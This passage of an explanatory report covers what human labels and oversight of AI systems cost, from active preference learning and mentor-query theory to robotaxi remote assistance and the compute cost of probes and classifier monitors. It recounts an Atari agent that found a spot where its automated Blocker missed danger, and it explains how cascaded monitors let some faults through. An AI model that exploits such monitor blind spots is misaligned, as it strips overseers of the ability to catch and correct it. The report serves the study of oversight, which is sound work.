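Asghari and colleagues tested this selection rule in March 2026 on Gemma, an open-weight Google model, in a 9-billion-parameter version that had not yet been through RLHF. They compared four algorithms, using 200,000 prompts for training, 1,000 for tuning and another 1,000 for the final score. The prompts covered writing, coding, mathematics, summarising and other common uses, and each received one label.

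| Algorithm | Who writes the answers | Pair to label | When the system learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline | Starting model | Random | Once, after all the labels are in |
| Periodic | Latest version, replaced every 25,600 labels | Random | From scratch at each replacement |
| Online | Current version | Random two of 16 | After every 64 labels |
| Information-directed exploration | Current version | Two of 16 with the highest variance | After every 64 labels |

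Earlier online methods tended to improve for a while and then collapse. The researchers prevented this by adding a small positive constant to every training signal.

Information-directed exploration did best and offline training worst. Information-directed exploration needed fewer than 20,000 labels to match offline training with 200,000, a tenfold reduction that would save about $234,000 at $1.30 a label. This gain combines the effects of fresh answers, continuous updates and selection. Comparing the two online algorithms comes closest to isolating the effect of selection. Information-directed exploration clearly did better in that comparison, but the researchers report the reduction in labels only relative to offline training.

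To project a thousandfold gain at a million labels, the researchers fitted each algorithm's win rate, which measures how often its answers beat the starting model's, with the curve

w(n) = 1 − 0.5·(n/a)^(−b)

where n is the number of labels and a and b are constants that differ between algorithms. Setting two such curves equal shows that the number of offline labels needed to match n chosen ones grows as n raised to the ratio of the two values of b. For 20,000 chosen labels to match 200,000 offline ones, and a million to match a billion, this ratio must be about 2.2. If it were 1.8, a million chosen labels would match about 230 million, and the gain would be 230-fold. A modest error in the fitted curves would thus remove most of the projected gain.

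### What the win rate leaves out

The same simulator, built on Gemini 1.5 Pro, supplied both the labels and the final scores. The researchers argue that Gemini is so much larger than Gemma that its preferences are complex enough to stand in for people's. But the simulator draws its choices from the same Bradley-Terry formula that the reward model assumes. Human labellers get tired, disagree with one another and contradict themselves in ways that no such formula captures. The theory predicts smaller savings under these conditions.

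The final score is the average probability that the simulator prefers the trained model's answer to the starting model's on the 1,000 held-out prompts. A fault that occurs on one prompt in 10,000 has about a 90% chance of never appearing in this test. A single appearance can lower the score by at most 0.1 percentage points, whether the answer is dangerous or merely clumsy. The experiment therefore supports a tenfold saving at equal average quality, but it doesn't show how many labels it would take to find and remove rare, serious faults.

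Selection might help with those as well. An algorithm that considers 16 answers per prompt has eight times as many chances to find a bad one as an algorithm that generates only two, and it will request a label if the heads disagree about that answer. However, all the heads share one underlying model. If they all score a harmful answer highly, the algorithm is unlikely to request a label for it. As with the narrow band of scam messages, someone would have to find the first example by other means.

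### When random selection does as well

The best evidence on how to choose judgements comes from experiments that vary only the selection rule. In *ActiveUltraFeedback*, Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) had 30 open-weight models answer each prompt. They compared several rules for choosing one pair of the answers, and asked an AI judge which answer in the pair was better. They then trained an 8-billion-parameter model on the labelled pairs by direct preference optimisation (DPO), which does not use a separate reward model. They also trained a reward model on the same labels. The table shows gains over the starting model in percentage points.

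| Rule for choosing a pair | System, average of four benchmarks | Reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 4.6 | 27.8 |
| Highest uncertainty (InfoMax) | 1.6 | 29.7 |
| Two answers likely to be the best (DTS) | 2.3 | 22.4 |
| Largest plausible difference in quality (DeltaUCB) | 12.0 | 33.9 |
| Answers from a large and a small model, without a judge (DeltaQwen) | 13.7 | 10.0 |

The researchers treat differences below 0.8 points for the system and 2 points for the reward model as noise. By that standard, choosing the most uncertain pairs was worse than choosing at random for training the system and no better for training a reward model. Choosing pairs for large differences in quality worked much better. Systems trained on 5,000 to 10,000 of these pairs outperformed those trained on 60,000 random pairs, which is the basis for the paper's figure of one-sixth of the labels. Reward models improved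 more gradually and needed about 40,000 chosen pairs to match those trained on the full dataset.

This seems to contradict Zhao and Jun, who want labels on close pairs, but the two results concern different uses of a label. A close pair helps a reward model to put similar answers in the right order, whereas DPO learns from the contrast between a good answer and a bad one, and two good answers offer little contrast. If DPO needs only that contrast, the judgement may be unnecessary. DeltaQwen assumes that a model with 32 billion parameters gives a better answer than one with 0.6 billion, and it produced the largest gain for the trained system without any labels. However, its lead came mostly from one benchmark, and it did much worse with two other training algorithms. Random selection performed well with those algorithms if the dataset was large.

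In *Random Is Hard to Beat*, Lee and colleagues (2026) compared random and active selection while a system learned by DPO from its own latest answers. Their active method chose the prompts on which the system's output was least predictable, then the pairs of answers with the largest estimated gap in reward. Across four models and several automated judges, this method did not consistently improve the win rate, and each cycle of selecting and training took about 20 times as long as with random selection. They suggest that a system's current answers are already so informative that a random sample is hard to improve on.

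They also checked general ability on seven standard benchmarks and found that the win rate could mislead. With a weak judge, some systems won more than 90% of comparisons while their benchmark accuracy fell by over 10 points, a case of over-optimisation. Active selection did help one fragile model, Gemma-2B. When it was trained for harmlessness, its accuracy fell by an average of 9.6 or 12.4 points with random selection, depending on the judge, because some runs collapsed, but hardly fell with active selection. The experiments cover only one active method and models with up to 7 billion parameters, so the result may not hold for larger models.

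Neither study repeats the Google DeepMind experiment. Both trained their systems by DPO, which uses no separate reward model, and Asghari and colleagues found that methods without a reward model were not competitive with theirs. Oh and colleagues also did not use an ensemble. Uncertainty may be more useful when the labels go to a reward model that learns alongside the system. Until someone publishes that comparison with human labellers, the tenfold figure is a poor guide to how much selection would save elsewhere.

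Whether selection saves money also depends on the price of a label. Suppose one chosen label replaces g random ones, a label costs p, and choosing it costs an extra s in computing. Selection is then cheaper if

s < (g − 1)·p

If g is 6, as in the best results from Melikidze and colleagues, spending up to $6.50 to choose a label that costs $1.30 is worthwhile, but the limit for an AI-written label is only 5 to 10 cents. Their pipeline generates 30 answers for every label, so this limit can matter. For an expert's judgement at $100, even a 10% improvement over random selection would justify spending $10 on computing. If g is 1, paying for selection isn't worthwhile, however much a label costs.

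### Buying correct answers instead of preferences

When software can check an answer, people don't need to compare outputs, but someone may still have to supply the correct answer to each problem. In *When Self-Belief Misleads*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) studied which problems are worth supplying answers for. They trained Qwen3 models on mathematics problems and supplied correct answers for only 20% of them. The usual approach for the rest is to let a model try each problem several times and treat its most common answer as correct. If that answer is wrong, training reinforces the mistake. Many of the runs eventually collapsed.

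Say a model tries a problem eight times, giving the answer 12 five times and 15 three times, and the correct answer is 15. Training on the majority answer then rewards exactly the attempts that it should discourage. The signal would be just as wrong if the split were seven to one. Yet a rule that looks for varied answers would rank the seven-to-one problem much lower, because the model appears more certain. (A seven-to-one majority is also more likely to be right, which is why the choice is difficult.)

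The researchers' method, CARE, trains two small classifiers to deal with this. One predicts whether the majority answer is correct, and the other how much the true answer would change the training signal. CARE keeps the most reliable majority answers, obtains labels where a correction should change the training signal most, and discards the remaining problems. The table gives average scores on six mathematics benchmarks.

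| Source of the answers | 1.7 billion parameters | 4 billion | 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| All answers correct | 26.7 | 41.1 | 44.6 |
| Majority answers only | 23.2 | 32.0 | 36.5 |
| 20% correct, chosen at random | 22.9 | 32.2 | 35.5 |
| 20% correct, most varied answers | 22.5 | 31.5 | 36.9 |
| 20% correct, chosen by CARE | 25.7 | 37.1 | 43.6 |

Supplying correct answers for a random fifth of the problems barely helped, and choosing the problems with the most varied answers was hardly better. With CARE, the same number of labels closed 89% of the gap between random selection and full labelling for the largest model. Part of this gain came from discarding bad data, since the other methods also improved when they trained only on the problems that had been given correct answers and ignored the majority answers. Wang and colleagues got worse results when they replaced CARE's second classifier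 with a random choice, so selection also contributed.

### Expert labels for content moderation

Google's advertising division has reported the largest reduction in labels. *Achieving 10,000x training data reduction with high-fidelity labels* (Krause and Chang, 2025) describes training small language models to recognise unsafe advertisements, such as clickbait. A language model first labels a large collection of ads. Software then groups similar ads and looks for neighbouring pairs in which one ad is labelled as clickbait and the other as harmless. Experts judge these pairs, the model learns from some of their labels, and the process repeats.

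The researchers compared training a model with 3.25 billion parameters on roughly 250 to 450 examples labelled by experts with training it on about 100,000 labelled by crowdworkers. They measured the model's agreement with experts by Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Using the expert labels raised kappa from 0.36 to 0.56 on the easier of two tasks and from 0.23 to 0.38 on the harder one. A model with 1.8 billion parameters improved by practically nothing, but it needed only a few hundred labels to do as well as it had with 100,000. The factor of 10,000 in the title refers to larger production models, for which the article gives no detailed results.

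The comparison changes both which ads are labelled and who labels them. Experts agreed with one another at a kappa of about 0.8, while the crowdworkers' labels agreed with the experts' at only 0.59 and 0.41. Krause and Chang report that their method reliably beats crowdsourced data only when label quality exceeds 0.8. They did not test experts on randomly chosen ads, which would have shown how much the selection contributed. It probably contributed a good deal, because fewer than 1% of ads are clickbait. Experts would have seen at most about four cases among 400 random ads, whereas about 40% of the selected examples were positive. Without the first model's rough labels, experts would have had to label many more ads to find as many clickbait examples.

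Fewer labels do not necessarily cost less. For the easier task, the experts labelled about 650 ads, including those used for evaluation, which makes 1,300 judgements if two experts judged each ad. At 8 cents each, the price of a simple hate-speech label, 100,000 crowd labels would cost $8,000. The experts would cost the same at about $6 a judgement. The greater benefit to Google may be speed when its rules change or a new kind of unsafe ad appears. In the worst case, a model then needs an entirely new set of labels, and Google can collect a few hundred much faster than 100,000.

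## When a learning system can stop asking for help

In active learning, a mistake is a loss of accuracy that later labels can repair, but a surgical robot or a driverless car can make mistakes that are impossible to repair. Such a system can't learn by trying everything, so it has to ask a person what to do, and every question takes up that person's time. Learning theorists have worked out when the questions can become rare without making the system unsafe.

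### The mentor model

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, study an agent that faces a new situation in each of T rounds. In each round, it either chooses an action itself or queries a mentor, who shows what they would do, and the agent then does the same. The payoff μ for a round is the probability of getting through it without a catastrophe, meaning any irreparable harm, if none has happened so far. The probability of getting through all the rounds is the product of the payoffs:

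μ₁ × μ₂ × … × μ_T

Small risks compound quickly when payoffs are multiplied across rounds. An agent with a payoff of 99.999% in every round has only a 0.005% chance of getting through a million rounds. Yet this agent looks excellent by the standard of most learning theory, which adds payoffs instead and requires only that the average loss per round shrink to zero.

The agent never observes the payoffs. A driver who overtakes on a blind bend and meets nobody learns that there was no crash, but not how likely one was. The agent therefore gets all its feedback from the mentor.

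Plaut and his co-authors want two things from a learning algorithm. Its regret, which is the mentor's chance of avoiding catastrophe minus the agent's, should approach zero as the number of rounds, T, grows. The number of queries should also be sublinear in T, meaning that the share of rounds with a query approaches zero. An agent that always asks in 1% of rounds does not meet this second requirement. An agent that makes √T queries does, since it asks 1,000 times in a million rounds (0.1%) and about 32,000 times in a billion (0.003%).

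To learn anything from past answers, the agent must be able to apply them to similar situations. The model assumes local generalisation:

|μ(x, m(x)) − μ(x, m(x′))| ≤ L · ‖x − x′‖

Here x is the current situation, x′ is an earlier one, m(x) is the mentor's action in x, and L is a constant. The assumption is that reusing the mentor's action from x′ in x, instead of taking m(x), changes the chance of avoiding catastrophe by at most L times the distance between the two situations. For example, spots of 3 mm and 3.1 mm on an X-ray probably carry similar risks of cancer, so the same decision should be about equally safe for both. If the risk jumped between those sizes, the assumption would hold only if the description of the spots placed them far apart.

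### Why an agent may have to keep asking

Local generalisation alone is not enough for an agent to stop asking for help safely. Plaut, Zhu and Russell prove that any algorithm that makes a sublinear number of queries has worst-case regret approaching 1. In some environments, the mentor is perfectly safe but the agent is almost certain to cause a catastrophe unless it keeps asking at a steady rate.

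The proof places all situations on a line from 0 to 1 and divides the line into equal sections. In each section, one of the agent's two actions is always safe and the other carries a small risk, which is highest in the middle and falls to zero at the edges. Because the risk is zero at the edges, the safe action can change from one section to the next without violating local generalisation. An answer about one section therefore gives the agent no information about the next, and an agent with fewer queries than sections has to guess in most of them.

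The number of sections must be much larger than the number of queries but much smaller than the number of rounds. Suppose there are a million rounds, 1,000 queries and 10,000 sections, and L is 1. At least 9,000 sections never receive a query. The agent picks the risky action in about half of these sections, which cover 450,000 rounds, and the risk of catastrophe in each of those rounds averages 1 in 40,000. Its chance of avoiding catastrophe is about e^(−450,000/40,000), or 1 in 77,000. With a million sections, the argument would fail, because the risk within such narrow sections stays so small that an agent that was wrong in every round would still have at least a 61% chance of avoiding catastrophe.

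### When questions can become rare

In that proof, the mentor's policy, the rule that assigns an action to each situation, can be arbitrarily complicated. The result changes if the policy belongs to a class that is simple enough to learn. One measure of simplicity is the VC dimension, the largest number of situations to which policies in the class can assign two actions in every possible combination. If content moderators remove every message that scores above some threshold, the VC dimension of their possible policies is 1, because no threshold removes a message and keeps a higher-scoring one. In the impossibility proof, the VC dimension equals the number of sections, which grows without limit.

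If the VC dimension is finite, and the situations are not concentrated on a few points, the regret and the share of rounds with a query can both approach zero. (A stricter measure of simplicity, the Littlestone dimension, makes the condition about concentration unnecessary.)

The proof combines two methods. A standard algorithm called Hedge gives every candidate policy a weight and, after a query, lowers the weights of those that would have acted differently from the mentor. This limits how many mistakes the agent makes. The agent also asks for help whenever a situation is too unlike those it has asked about, which limits how dangerous each mistake can be. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the agent makes about 100 mistakes over a million rounds in one dimension. Each carries a 1 in 10,000 risk of catastrophe, so together they add about 1 percentage point to the total risk. Over a billion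 rounds, it makes about 1,000 mistakes with a risk of one in a million each, which adds 0.1 percentage points.

A longer run is safer because the algorithm takes the run's length into account from the start and applies a stricter test of familiarity when the run is longer.

### An algorithm that checks for familiar situations

*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends the result to agents that must also earn a high reward, since a surgical robot that never operates is safe but useless. It covers environments where an action can permanently change what happens next. In one example, an agent has two untried actions, one leading to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. Without help or prior knowledge, the agent cannot tell which is which.

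Their algorithm does the following in each round:

1. It picks an action at random, in proportion to the weights of the candidate policies that recommend it.
2. It finds the most similar stored situation in which the mentor chose that same action.
3. If even that situation is further away than a fixed threshold, the agent asks the mentor, copies the answer and stores it.
4. Otherwise it takes the action it picked. With a small fixed probability, it also asks the mentor what they would have done and adjusts the weights.

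The comparison in step 2 is stricter than a general test of familiarity because the action has to match as well as the situation. Before a car drives around a stopped lorry, it has to find an earlier case in which the mentor drove around something similar. Cases in which the mentor waited behind a lorry don't count, however many there are.

The number of queries grows at most in proportion to

T^((2n+1)/(2n+2))

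where n is the number of dimensions needed to describe a situation. Dividing by T gives the share of rounds with a query, T^(−1/(2n+2)). The table ignores constants, so it shows how the share changes with n and T but does not predict the rate for any real system.

| Dimensions (n) | Share of rounds with a query, T = 1 million | Share, T = 1 billion | Increase in T that halves the share |
|---|---|---|---|
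| 1 | 3.2% | 0.56% | 16 times |
| 2 | 10% | 3.2% | 64 times |
| 10 | 53% | 39% | 4.2 million times |
| 100 | 93% | 90% | about 6 × 10⁶⁰ times |

With 100 dimensions, the agent depends on help almost as much after a billion rounds as after a million. The number of stored answers needed to have one near every possible situation grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. A driverless car would need more than ten dimensions to track the position and speed of three other road users. But the bound is for the worst case, and most possible combinations of positions and speeds never occur on a road. Plaut and colleagues also suggest that giving the agent existing data at the start could considerably reduce the number of queries.

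Even in one dimension, the total number of queries keeps rising, from about 32,000 after a million rounds to 5.6 million after a billion. If each answer takes a minute, the mentor's total work grows from about 530 hours to 94,000, although the share of rounds with a query falls by more than 80%.

The mentor must also remain available for the whole run, because the agent keeps making the random queries in step 4 at the same rate until the last round. For a million rounds in one dimension, it asks in about 3% of even the most familiar situations. Longer runs have a lower rate from the start. If the length of the run is unknown, the agent can start with a short horizon and repeatedly double it, so that the rate falls in steps.

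### Mentors and tasks that change

The theorems assume that the mentor follows the same policy throughout, but over several years, laws, company rules and the people who answer the queries change. If a city bans right turns at red lights, a car with hundreds of stored answers from before the ban will treat the situation as familiar and turn. Its occasional random queries will reveal the change, but the old answers will stay in its memory because the algorithm never deletes any. The operator would have to find and remove them, then pay for new ones.

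The agent must also start with a class of candidate policies that includes the mentor's. If none of the candidates matches what the mentor does, adjusting their weights will not produce one that does, and the limit on the number of mistakes no longer holds.

The mentor's own safety matters even more, since regret only compares the agent with the mentor. A mentor who causes a catastrophe in one round out of 100,000 will almost certainly cause one within a million rounds, and any agent can match that. In the 2024 paper, Plaut and colleagues suggest that if no mentor is almost always safe, it may be better not to use AI for the task. The mentor can be mediocre in other ways. The 2025 paper describes a 2019 proof by Kosoy in which an agent with a mediocre mentor eventually achieves the best possible reward. The proof requires that the mentor never take an unsafe action and sometimes take the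 best one, and that the agent choose among a finite number of hypotheses about its environment.

Real mentors do give bad advice. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, from the office of Senator Edward J. Markey, describes how a driverless Waymo taxi illegally passed a school bus that had its stop sign out. Federal accident investigators found that the car had relied on incorrect information from a remote worker.

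An agent whose work keeps changing may not ask for help less often over time, even if its mentor is perfect. The bound on queries includes the distance between the two most dissimilar situations the agent has met, raised to the power n, where n is the number of dimensions. If that distance doubles, this part of the bound doubles in one dimension but grows 1,024-fold in ten.

Suppose a system gets a new kind of task every 10,000 rounds and needs 500 queries to learn each kind. It will ask for help in 5% of rounds for as long as new kinds keep arriving, however well it remembers the old ones. If it does well and people start giving it a new kind every 5,000 rounds, the rate doubles to 10%. The rate can still fall if learning each kind of task makes the next one easier to learn. In the worst case, earlier answers give no information about the new task, just as they give none about a new section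 of the line in the impossibility proof.

All these results also assume that the agent can measure exactly how similar two situations are. Plaut and colleagues compare this to a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs, which nobody has yet built. An agent that mistakes a new situation for a familiar one won't ask for help.

### An early attempt to replace the overseer

A mistake of this sort spoiled part of an experiment in *Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017). The researchers wanted agents to learn three Atari games without a single catastrophe. Since nothing in an Atari game is really catastrophic, they chose an outcome in each game to count as one: moving the paddle close to the bottom of the screen in Pong, shooting one's own barriers in Space Invaders, and losing a life on the first level in Road Runner.

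In an experiment by Saunders and colleagues, one of the researchers watched every frame of a slowed-down game for the first four and a half hours and blocked any action that was about to cause a catastrophe. The team then trained an image classifier, the Blocker, to imitate these decisions, and it oversaw the agent for another 12 to 24 hours with the game at full speed. They set the Blocker to err on the side of blocking.

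The agents learned Pong and Space Invaders without any catastrophes. In Road Runner, dying at the right moment lets the player repeat the easy first level and collect more points. The Blocker reduced deaths in this game from 0.005 per frame to 0.0001, a factor of 50. An earlier version had failed after 16 million frames, when the agent discovered that it could wait for its pursuer in the top right corner, where the Blocker did not detect the danger. Deaths rose almost to the level of an agent with no oversight. The researchers needed only 20 minutes to correct wrong labels among the 20,000 training frames, and the retrained Blocker cut the death rate to a twentieth.

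The Blocker had to keep running even once the human overseer was no longer needed, because agents that were penalised for catastrophes but not blocked never stopped causing them. Even after an agent had mastered Pong, it still attempted a forbidden move about once in every hundred games, probably because further training made it forget the penalty.

Saunders and colleagues estimated the human labour with a simple formula:

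watching time = t × ρ × N

Here t is the time a person needs for one observation, ρ is the number of observations for each attempted catastrophe, and N is the number of attempted catastrophes that the Blocker needs as examples. For Pong, 0.8 seconds × 166 × 120 is about 4.4 hours. But once the agent had learned to avoid the bottom of the screen, it attempted a catastrophe only about once in 100,000 frames, so collecting the same 120 examples would have taken 110 days of continuous watching, or about 333 eight-hour shifts.

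Other games would have taken longer to oversee. In Montezuma's Revenge, an agent might need 100 million frames to reach every room with a ledge it could fall from, and watching them all would take a person at least a year. The researchers concluded that their method would not scale. Among other remedies, they proposed that the person stop watching until the agent approached something new. Plaut and his co-authors later proved mathematical guarantees for that idea.

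Robotics researchers are still trying to automate the overseer's job. *UniIntervene++* (2026) uses a second learning agent to decide when to interrupt a robot, what the robot should do instead and when to hand back control, but a person can take over in an emergency.

### Safety drivers on California's roads

Driverless cars have a longer public record of human help than coding agents, which also ask their users questions. Companies first test the cars with a safety driver, who sits inside and watches everything the car does, as the overseer did in Pong. Later they remove the driver, and the car contacts a remote assistant when it needs advice.

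California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) has issued permits for testing autonomous vehicles with a safety driver since 2014 and without one since 2018. California DMV's *Over 4 Million Test Miles Logged by Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders* (2025) reports that companies drove 4.5 million test miles in the year to November 2024, 88% of them with a safety driver. The total exceeded 9 million the following year. California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) reports that 4.2 million of those miles were driverless, so safety drivers were present for little more than half.

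Companies nevertheless used safety drivers for more miles than before, about 4.8 million compared with 3.9 million. One year's change is weak evidence of a trend, particularly as the total had also been above 9 million in the year to November 2023. These figures exclude commercial service, which requires a different permit.

Since April 2026, California has required at least 50,000 test miles with a safety driver before a self-driving car can be tested without one, and 500,000 for a heavy lorry. Assuming an average speed of 20 miles an hour, 50,000 miles take 2,500 hours and cost $50,000 in wages at $20 an hour. This is a small fixed cost for a company with thousands of cars, but 50,000 miles may not be enough to establish that a car is safe.

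### Remote assistants per vehicle

The continuing cost is remote assistance. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that about 70 assistants were on duty at any time in February 2026 for 3,000 vehicles, or about one for every 43 vehicles. The vehicles drove over 4 million miles and provided over 400,000 rides a week.

The ratio of cars to assistants overstates each assistant's load because many of the cars are parked or charging. If the cars average 20 miles an hour, about 1,200 are moving at a typical moment, or 17 for each assistant. A safety driver would spend three minutes on each mile, compared with about 11 seconds of an assistant's paid time. The assistants' paid time comes to 1.8 minutes per ride, or 59 cents at $20 an hour. The actual labour cost is probably different, since about half the assistants work in the Philippines and the calculation leaves out mechanics, cleaners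 and other people who look after the cars.

Waymo's figures are for staff on duty, not requests. In February 2026, Senator Markey asked seven companies how often their vehicles use remote assistance, and all of them declined to say. Waymo did write in its reply that requests per mile have fallen materially over time, and that the car resolves the vast majority of its requests before an assistant answers. The reported fall agrees with the theory, but nobody outside the company can check its size. Total requests could still be rising, because Waymo keeps adding cars and cities.

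Motional, another of the seven companies, said that about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 involved unusual stationary obstacles, and that about 6% do now. It credits better lane changes and other avoidance manoeuvres for the drop, and it also trains its system on routes that its assistants have reviewed. The company has evidently solved a problem it used to pay people to handle, but the percentages don't show whether it needs less help overall. If the number of other requests stayed constant, the total fell by almost 90%, but if that number increased tenfold, the total rose by about 6%.

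A driverless vehicle, unlike the agent in the mentor model, can act before it gets an answer. Aurora's lorries pull off the road if no assistant responds, according to *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026). A car that can stop safely needs help less urgently, so each assistant can look after more cars. But stopping does not always solve the problem. In January 2023, San Francisco officials complained of driverless cars blocking traffic for anything from minutes to hours. If everything else has failed, Tesla lets its remote staff drive a stranded car at up to 10 miles an hour, so that the car does not have to wait for someone to come and move it.

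An average request rate is also a poor guide to how many assistants a company needs when demand peaks. When a power cut switched off traffic lights in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo cars stopped in the road. The company has since updated them to cope better with dark traffic lights. An unfamiliar event like this can affect hundreds of cars at once, but the calculations for the mentor model are for one agent with a mentor who is always free. Companies must therefore either pay assistants who have little to do on ordinary days or accept that cars will sometimes wait for help.

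### Disengagement counts

For years, the best-known measure of how much help these cars needed was the number of disengagements, or times a safety driver took control because of a technology failure or some other concern. California published the counts annually, and people often compared companies by dividing miles by disengagements. California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test* (2026) points out that the reports were not designed for this.

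Disengagement counts depend on the driver as well as the car. A driver who takes over at the first sign of confusion produces more disengagements than one who waits, and companies can train their drivers differently. The California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* explains that the disengagement reports included precautionary and routine takeovers and gave no meaningful insight into safety.

Miles per disengagement also depends on where a company tests. Once its cars can manage a district without help, the company can move them to commercial service there, and that driving no longer appears in the disengagement reports. Safety drivers then spend more time in new places and with new software, which give them more reason to intervene. A company's miles per disengagement could therefore fall even as its cars improved. The advocacy group Consumer Watchdog notes that the figure for Nuro, one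 of the companies Markey questioned, dropped from 2,044 miles in 2024 to 646 in 2025. Nuro's cars may have become worse, its tests harder or its drivers more careful, and we can't tell which from the figure alone.

California abolished disengagement reports in April 2026. Companies must now report hard braking during tests and driving system failures that make a test driver take over. They must also report when a driverless car gets stuck in a traffic lane until a person drives it away, and how many minutes it was stuck. These events are more closely connected to safety than disengagements were, and their counts are harder to change by training drivers differently. The new rules don't require companies to report routine requests to remote assistants, so outsiders still can't calculate how often a driverless car asks for help.

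## What automated monitors cost to run

Developers can't rely on a system to ask for help whenever it should, so they also run monitors to check its actions. In the formula for the total bill, c is the cost of running a monitor on each action, so even a small c matters once N, the number of actions, reaches the millions. The main financial reason to run a monitor is to lower q, the share of actions that people review, but the false positive rate limits how far q can fall.

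### What each kind of monitor reads

The cheapest kind of monitor is a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity. A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. For each token, every layer of the model computes a list of several thousand numbers, called activations, and passes them to the next layer. A linear probe multiplies each of these numbers by a weight learned from labelled examples and adds up the results. A high total means the activations resemble those the model produces when it processes harmful text. Since the model has to compute the activations anyway, the only extra computation is the probe's own arithmetic.

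A text classifier is a separate language model, usually a small one, that developers have trained for one task, such as detecting whether a conversation helps someone make weapons. It can't reuse the monitored model's computation, so it has to process all the text itself.

The third kind of monitor is a general-purpose language model with written instructions. It reads the whole transcript of an agent's run, including the agent's commands, their results and often its written reasoning, and flags anything that looks wrong. Using one frontier agent to monitor another in this way is typical, according to *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests frontier models before release.

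A language model performs roughly two arithmetic operations per parameter for each token. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) uses this rule to compare the computation needed for a probe on the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model with that for a separate 4-billion-parameter classifier. The table adds a monitor as large as the Gemma model.

| Monitor | Operations per token | Share of the monitored model's computing |
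|---|---|---|
| Linear probe on every layer | 377,000 | 0.0007% |
| Text classifier with 4 billion parameters | 8 billion | 15% |
| Transcript reader with 27 billion parameters | 54 billion | 100% |

Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) give similar figures in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*. They put the cost of their probes at less than a ten-thousandth of that of language-model monitors, and warn that using a comparably capable model to monitor every interaction could double the cost of running a system.

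These shares assume that the monitor reads each token only once. If an agent takes 200 actions and each adds 500 tokens to the transcript, the transcript ends up 100,000 tokens long. A monitor that rereads the whole transcript after every action processes about 10 million tokens, 100 times as many. It can avoid most of this repetition by storing its intermediate results, a technique Cunningham and colleagues also use to check an answer while the model is still writing it. Reading the transcript once at the end also keeps the token count low, but by then the agent has already acted.

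### Passing cases from cheap monitors to expensive ones

Developers rarely have to choose a single monitor. They can run a cheap one on everything and escalate only the cases it flags.

If a system performs one million actions a day, a cheap monitor might send 1% of them, or 10,000, to a stronger monitor, which might send 5% of those, or 500, to people. At five minutes per action, human review would take about 42 hours a day and cost about $833 at $20 an hour. Having people review every action would take more than 83,000 hours a day.

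The cost of computing also falls. If each action uses 2 cents of computing, the system costs $20,000 a day to run, and monitoring every action with an equally large model would cost about $20,000 more. Using that model on 1% of the actions costs $200 a day, and a probe on the rest would cost pennies. People are now the larger monitoring expense, at four times the cost of the computing.

In the formula, q is the product of the two shares, 1% × 5% = 0.05%. The review work grows in proportion to the traffic unless one of the shares falls.

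| Actions per day | Cases for the stronger monitor | Cases for people | Hours of review per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 10,000 | 500 | 42 |
| 10 million | 100,000 | 5,000 | 417 |
| 100 million | 1 million | 50,000 | 4,167 |

To stay at 42 hours with 10 million actions, the operator has to reduce the share of actions sent to people from 1 in 2,000 to 1 in 20,000. Better monitors can achieve only part of that reduction. Suppose 20 of the original 500 cases are real faults and 480 are false positives. With ten times the traffic and one-tenth the false positive rate, there are still 480 false positives, but there are now 200 real faults. Reviewing all 680 cases takes 57 hours. Returning to 42 hours without missing more faults would also require quicker reviews or a system that commits faults less often.

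Operators can always cut the workload by raising the threshold at which the first monitor flags a case, but cases it doesn't flag never reach the stronger monitor or the reviewers. If the first monitor catches 95% of faults and the second catches 90% of those, 14.5% of all faults are missed. It therefore makes sense to let the cheap first monitor flag too much. If the next monitor can dismiss its false positives, they use only a little computing, whereas a false positive from the last monitor takes five minutes of somebody's time.

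### Anthropic's classifiers over two generations

The clearest measurements of how monitoring costs change over time come from Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, which block requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic trained them on artificial examples based on a constitution, a written set of rules about what is and isn't allowed.

In the first generation of constitutional classifiers, one classifier checked the user's prompt and another checked the answer. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that they added 23.7% to the computing needed to run the model, even though the researchers had built them from Claude 3.5 Haiku, a smaller model than Sonnet, to limit the increase. The classifiers also raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 real conversations, or about 19 extra refusals.

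Cunningham and colleagues rebuilt this system as a baseline for three later designs.

| System | Computing (baseline = 100) | Share of real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline: separate checks of prompt and answer | 100 | 0.073% |
| One classifier that reads the answer together with the prompt | 150 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one for flagged cases | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a classifier for flagged cases | 3.5 | 0.050% |

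Overhead fell by a factor of almost 29 between generations, although it first rose by half because a larger model was used to check the answers. A newer model and better software later cut the cost of this check to a third, not counting any savings from escalation.

Suppose the larger classifier costs 1 unit per conversation. The small classifier costs a third of a unit, reads every conversation and passes about 10% to the larger one, so the total is 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 units per conversation. The small classifier accounts for 77% of that, so making the larger one cheaper would save little. The researchers therefore replaced the small classifier with a probe, which costs almost nothing and passed 5.5% of real traffic to the larger classifier. That cut the total to about 0.055 units, roughly an eighth of the earlier figure.

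The paper doesn't give the new overhead as a share of the guarded model's compute. If the rebuilt baseline added the same 23.7% as the original, the final system adds about 0.8%. This is a rough estimate, since the two generations guarded different versions of Claude.

The evidence that false positives fell is weaker. Cunningham and colleagues report a refusal rate of 0.05%, compared with 0.38% for the first generation, but their rebuilt version of the first generation refused only 0.073%, and the two intermediate designs refused less than the final one. All these rates also depend on where the researchers set the threshold. They may overstate false positives too, because some of the refused requests may have been harmful, though very few people ask a chatbot for help with such weapons.

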